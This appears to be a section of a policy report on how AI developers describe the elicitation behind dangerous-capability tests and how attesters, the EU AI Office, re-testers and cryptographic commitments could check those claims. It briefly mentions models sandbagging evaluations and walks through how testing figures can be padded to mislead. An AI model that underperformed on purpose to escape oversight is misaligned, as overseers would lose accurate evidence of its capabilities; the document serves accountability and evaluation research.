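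Those entries are now several generations old. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026. Readers of Google's newer reports may also need more than one document. The company published a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to content-safety testing. Reusing a method makes scores comparable, but a scaffold that suited the old model may not suit the new one, so a developer should say whether it checked that the scaffold still works well.

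### Critics and replies

Reviewers outside the companies have been harsher. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones, and doubted that its tests would catch new dangerous capabilities. Length is an unreliable guide to a card's quality, though. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that system cards need to show the public more rigorously how the evidence supports each claim, rather than add pages. For the packaging test, for example, OpenAI carefully describes the data, the scoring and the threshold, but a single line on token limits would support the conclusion better than another page of the same detail.

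Anthropic's longer reports have also drawn criticism. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the card for Opus 5.5's predecessor, thezvi objected that the tests of autonomy were saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". He also questioned why Opus 5 needed lighter biological safeguards than Claude Fable 5 when it did slightly better on virology than a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 had other limitations, such as wasting effort on checking its own work and making tasks more elaborate than necessary.

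Those limitations sound like ones that elicitation can reduce. An attacker could tell the model to check its work once and keep the plan simple, or have a second model enforce those rules. This might not work, but two days of trying would be much more informative than the description. If Anthropic tried and failed, publishing that would strengthen its case without weakening security.

The card for Opus 5.5 partly answers the complaint about vibes. Anthropic says that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with its conclusions. METR (2026) calls its part in that testing preliminary. It had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. It also says that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the agreement is modest support for Anthropic's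 conclusions.

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argued in 2024 that secrecy mattered little, because the elicitation in dangerous-capability tests seemed "quite basic" and the companies had no powerful techniques to hide. That judgement of the techniques is now out of date, given tests with 64 helper agents. But the piece also proposed comparing private scaffolds with the best open one, which would still fill some of the blanks in Astra's form.

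Developers have rarely answered such objections test by test. OpenAI's usual reply is to warn that scores are lower bounds, which is correct but doesn't tell readers how far the scores fall below the true values. Google faced a more basic complaint in spring 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had launched without a safety report, which critics saw as a breach of the company's public commitments. Google replied that it had tested the model and that a report was coming. The version that Reed and colleagues scored is dated 27 June, about three months after the launch.

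OpenAI published Astra's card on the day the release began. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on the medical test HealthBench because it had misconfigured the original runs. The wrong scores had been in the card for almost three weeks. HealthBench doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but a similar fault could occur in any of the other tests.

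## Checking a summary without publishing the recipe

OpenAI found and corrected its own mistake in Astra's HealthBench scores. Readers of the card could not have spotted it from the numbers, and they could not spot mistakes in most other summary figures either. When a developer reports ten attempts per task and sixty hours of staff time, outsiders have to take its word for both figures and trust that the testers used those hours well.

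Someone can check whether a summary's figures are true by comparing them with records such as logs, bills and time sheets, and a careful accountant could do most of this. Checking whether the effort was adequate means judging whether a realistic attacker could get more from the model, which takes skill at elicitation and knowledge of the subject. Both checks matter because a developer can mislead readers with true figures as well as false ones. As an example of false evidence, McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars.

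### A thousand attempts with a poor prompt

Suppose a developer wants its chorale test to look impressive. It keeps the prompt that never names the right notation and raises the number of attempts per melody from 10 to 1,000, which means editing one number in a settings file. A second developer has the same model and scaffold. It spends four hours reading failed answers, adds the notation to the prompt and stops at ten attempts. (The figures are invented.)

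| | Padded test | Careful test |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per melody | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total attempts on 100 melodies | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens, at 20,000 per attempt | 2 billion | 20 million |
| Computing cost, at $10 per million tokens | $20,000 | $200 |
| Time spent reading failures | None | 4 hours |
| Melodies solved | 36 | 70 |

Every figure for the padded test is accurate. The developer can report a thousand failures in a row for each of the 64 unsolved melodies, which puts the success rate on each below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. But that bound holds only for the padded test's prompt. When the prompt named the notation, the same model solved at least 34 of those 64 melodies within ten attempts.

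Extra attempts can make up for a fault only if it occurs at random rather than every time. Suppose the model harmonises a melody correctly 30% of the time and chooses the readable notation in 1% of attempts. It then passes 0.3% of the time, so ten attempts would almost certainly all fail, but a thousand would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Some figures are even easier to inflate. If the average attempt stops after 20,000 tokens, a developer can raise the limit from 50,000 to 5 million at almost no cost, so a report should give the tokens used as well as the limit. Staff time looks larger when a developer reports one total for many tests. STREAM's sample text does this, with six full-time researchers working on elicitation for eight weeks, or about 1,900 hours.

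Outsiders can check a summary's claims in four main ways without making the recipe public. They can view the details in private and vouch for them, which is called attestation. A regulator can receive the details in confidence. Another team can test the model again. The developer can also lock its records cryptographically for a later audit.

| Check | Cost | Leak risk | Dependence on the developer | What the public learns |
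|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Days or weeks of specialists' time | A few more people see the recipe | High, since the developer supplies the records and often picks the attester | A verdict and, ideally, the evidence behind it |
| Confidential filing | Time to write the report, and expert staff to read it | A government office holds sensitive files | High, though a regulator can demand more | Perhaps a high-level summary |
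| Independent re-testing | Weeks of work, plus computing | Outsiders may handle a less guarded model and develop a recipe of their own | Moderate, since they need access but not the developer's methods | A second score at a known budget |
| Cryptographic commitment | Very little at first, more at the audit | Almost none until the audit | High, since the developer decides what to include | Whether the records have changed |

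### Attestation

Under STREAM, how much a third party must vouch for depends on which details the developer withholds. If the developer withholds methods of getting round safeguards, a footnote requires only that it has shared them with a third party, such as a government institute. Where only sensitive details could show that the elicitation was rigorous, the standard calls for the third party to attest that it was. This attestation is much more useful than confirmation that material was shared, because an institute may receive jailbreaks without ever examining them.

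An attestation such as "We reviewed the elicitation and found it thorough" gives readers little information. A better statement for the chorale test might read: "We read 60 failed attempts, chosen at random. We then spent two days on our own prompts, which raised the score from 35 to 37. We did not see the training data." Readers can then judge how much the attester checked and how much it would probably have missed.

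Neither check has to take long for a simple test. An attester can confirm the number of attempts and recalculate the score from the logs in a few hours. Reading 60 chorale transcripts at ten minutes each would take ten hours, though the record of one long hacking exercise could take a day to read.

METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss is a good precedent because the public could see both METR's criticism of the training data and OpenAI's response. Reviewers who attest to a developer's claims should also state the limits of their work, as METR did for Claude Opus 5.5, because a developer benefits from having a respected name in its report regardless of what the reviewer checked.

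Critics can fairly object that attestation only shifts readers' trust from the developer to the attester, who may rely on that developer for access, fees and future invitations. Attesters are also hard to replace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models.

Using an attester shifts trust to someone with less to gain from a low score. Two attesters can also work separately and publish their disagreements. Better still, outsiders can test the attesters. A government institute could prepare several sets of test records, plant a fault such as the missing notation in some of them, and count how many faults each attester finds. Publishing the detection rates would give readers a better reason to trust an attester than a list of qualifications would.

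Payment is harder to deal with. The European Union's code of practice for AI defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. How strict this is depends on whether it rules out an evaluator that earns most of its income from one company. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has held a workshop on this subject and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

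### Confidential filing in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Those four and xAI were the five developers marked "Not Mentioned" in the 2025 comparison of elicitation reporting.

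The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's section on elicitation. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what misusers could do, minimise deception by the model, including sandbagging, and match the scaffolds and tools people are likely to use with the model.

The appendix gives no figures for these misusers. But the Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe one kind of attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. Sixty hours of testing by an engineer and a music graduate would fall far short of that. A developer could write a similar profile for each misuse scenario, and a regulator could then check whether the testing came close to matching it.

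Under Measure 7.3, a signatory's report to the AI Office must describe how the testers elicited and scored the model and how scores compare across model versions and settings. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Because the samples include inputs, the AI Office may see some of the actual prompts as well as a summary. Measure 7.7 allows redactions only where national security laws require them.

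Five random samples will usually expose a common fault but can easily miss a rarer one. If half of all attempts in the chorale test used the unreadable notation, five random attempts would have a 97% chance of including at least one. If only 5% did, the chance would fall to 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 samples to raise it to 95%. To recognize the fault, someone would still have to know what notation the checking program accepts.

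The samples help much less with checking whether the figures are true. Five transcripts can't confirm that the developer made 100,000 attempts. The developer also draws the samples itself, so the regulator has to trust that they are random.

Signatories normally have to provide the report by the time they put the model on the market, but they can delay it by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. They have to send an interim report in the meantime, but it need not describe the elicitation. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the regulator learns how hard it was tested.

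The public may learn almost nothing, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summarised report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the measure does not mention elicitation, so a developer could comply and still leave most of the one-page form blank.

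This is odd, because the developer will already have written a description of its elicitation for the regulator. Publishing the counts, limits and failure types from that description would take little extra work. The AI Office could also publish a short statement on whether each report met Appendix 3.2, adding an attestation to the filing.

The AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to request documents from developers, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq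 reports that one group of requests covered safety, security, monitoring and independent external evaluations.

The Commission hasn't named the companies that received its requests, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that they included leading developers (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risk fines. A regulator is better placed than a private attester to check whether figures are true, because it can demand the logs and punish false answers.

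To judge whether the effort was adequate, the AI Office needs people who could have done the elicitation themselves. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led drafting of this chapter supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also criticised the Commission's hiring rules and pointed to the UK's institute, which had recruited from the leading AI companies by offering salaries that were unusually high for government.

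### Independent re-testing

The Commission intends to test advanced models itself as well as relying on filings. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for these tests. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office also asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of such models.

Outside testers can repeat the developer's work or try methods of their own. The Frontier Model Forum especially recommends replicating results that are surprising or close to a threshold, and says replication often reveals subtle problems such as errors in the original setup. Replicating HealthBench with the intended settings would probably have exposed OpenAI's mistake. But an exact replication of the padded chorale test would cost another $20,000 and produce about 36 again.

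A methodology review examines a test's design without running the test. Reviewers might notice that a hacking exercise rewards puzzle-solving more than skill at real attacks. They can't catch faults that appear only when the test runs, so they might approve the chorale test unless they happened to compare its prompt with its checking program.

The best way to check whether a developer tested its model hard enough is to have outsiders try to beat the developer's score. Suppose two engineers get ten working days, $20,000 of computing and a set of practice melodies. They don't see the developer's prompts at first, since they might copy the developer's mistakes. When they have chosen their best setup, someone else runs it on the scored melodies. If the score rises from 35 to 70, the public learns that the original testing was inadequate without anyone having to publish a prompt.

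The teams should agree in advance on what counts as beating the score, because on 100 melodies a rise from 35 to 39 could easily be luck. If the outsiders fail to do better, they can look at the developer's setup and spend a few more days trying to improve it, since the developer may have found a trick they missed.

How much outsiders can attempt depends on the access the developer gives them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access and match them to standards in the EU Code. The last column of the table below applies their levels to re-testing.

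| Level | Access and information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit | What re-testers could try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only; minimal information | Best practice | Minor updates or low-risk models | Better prompts, scaffolds and budgets |
| AL2 | Some view of the model's internals; substantial information | State of the art | Large jumps in capability | The same, aimed at known weak points |
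| AL3 | Full view of the internals, and fine-tuning; comprehensive information | More innovative methods | Release decisions that rest on the result | Further training, as an attacker with the weights could do |

Outsiders with AL1 access could have found the notation fault if they also had the melodies and the checking program. But they could not have tested whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden skill. A re-test at AL1 or AL2 is therefore weak evidence that a model would be harmless if someone had its weights.

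Time also limits what outside testers can do. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code gives 20 business days, including time to design and debug the tests, as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That is twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. A re-test that ends after four days may show only that the testers ran out of time.

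Waiting until the model is public solves the problem of time but creates others. Safeguards on the released version can hide what the model can do, and request limits can keep testers from making enough attempts. Any harm from a mistaken release decision may also have begun by then.

Earlier cases suggest that re-testing is worth the effort. Google's researchers got far higher scores on Meta's hacking tests than the previous testers had, and Nvidia did the same on ARC-AGI-3. Neither case was a blind contest with an agreed budget on a secret biology test, so they can't show how often entrants in such a contest would beat a developer's score.

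Outsiders can also do worse than the developer. If an outside team had used the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, with its memory fault, and failed to beat OpenAI's score, that would have been evidence about the harness. A higher score from outsiders is therefore strong evidence of under-elicitation, but the strength of the evidence from a failed attempt depends on the team's skill and budget.

OpenAI's viral shell packaging test, where Astra came closest to the Critical threshold, is a natural candidate for this kind of check. Software can score the answers, and a re-tester would mainly need the data, the model and the same tools. OpenAI would have to limit who saw the data, but it could safely publish the new score and the budget.

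Besides expense, the main drawback is the security risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and that an honest one could carry know-how from one company to another. Even limited access to a model's internals can reveal commercial secrets, because the probabilities the model gives to possible next words contain clues about its size and design. Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, nondisclosure agreements and on-site reading rooms, which other industries already use. These take staff time to set up, so a developer that waits until the week before release will struggle to offer more than AL1.

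### Locking the records for a later audit

A developer can also use a cryptographic hash to let an auditor check later that its records haven't changed. The hash is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a digest. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different digest, and with a modern hash nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. The developer puts its prompts, settings and logs in a file with a long random number and publishes the file's digest. Years later, an auditor can recalculate the digest from the original file and see whether it matches the published one.

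The random number protects short secrets. Without it, an attacker could guess a prompt's wording, hash each guess and look for a match.

For a large test, the developer can hash every attempt separately, then combine the digests in pairs until only one remains. It can later reveal a single attempt without the rest. In the padded test of 100,000 attempts, an auditor would need only an attempt's log, its random number and 17 other digests to confirm that the attempt belonged to the published set.

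This also fixes the weakness in the EU's five samples. If the developer has to publish the digest first, the AI Office can pick the attempts at random, and the developer can't swap in better ones. If the developer had falsified 1% of the logs, an auditor who opened 300 at random would have a 95% chance of drawing at least one falsified log.

A matching digest proves that the developer had those exact records when it published the digest, but not that the records are complete or genuine. A developer could invent its logs before hashing them, or run ten setups and publish a digest for only the one with the lowest score. It could also claim to have lost a file that it doesn't want checked.

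Developers can close some of these gaps by registering every run in a numbered public list before it starts, so that readers can see if a result is missing. They could also commit to their danger thresholds in advance. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state whether the developer registered its interpretation of the results beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. A developer with sensitive thresholds could still register them publicly by publishing only a digest.

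An auditor cannot detect an invented log from its digest alone. The auditor may have to run the same prompt on the same version of the model and compare success rates, since individual answers will vary. The developer would therefore have to keep the old model as well as the logs. The Code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release, but a description is not enough to rerun an evaluation.

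More advanced tools could reduce an auditor's need to see the secrets. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run a test without exposing the data inside. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a particular model earned a particular score with a hidden prompt. But the proof would work equally well for the padded test and the careful one, so somebody would still have to judge the prompt. Charnock and colleagues think such tools will probably have to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require all the parties to be online at the same time.
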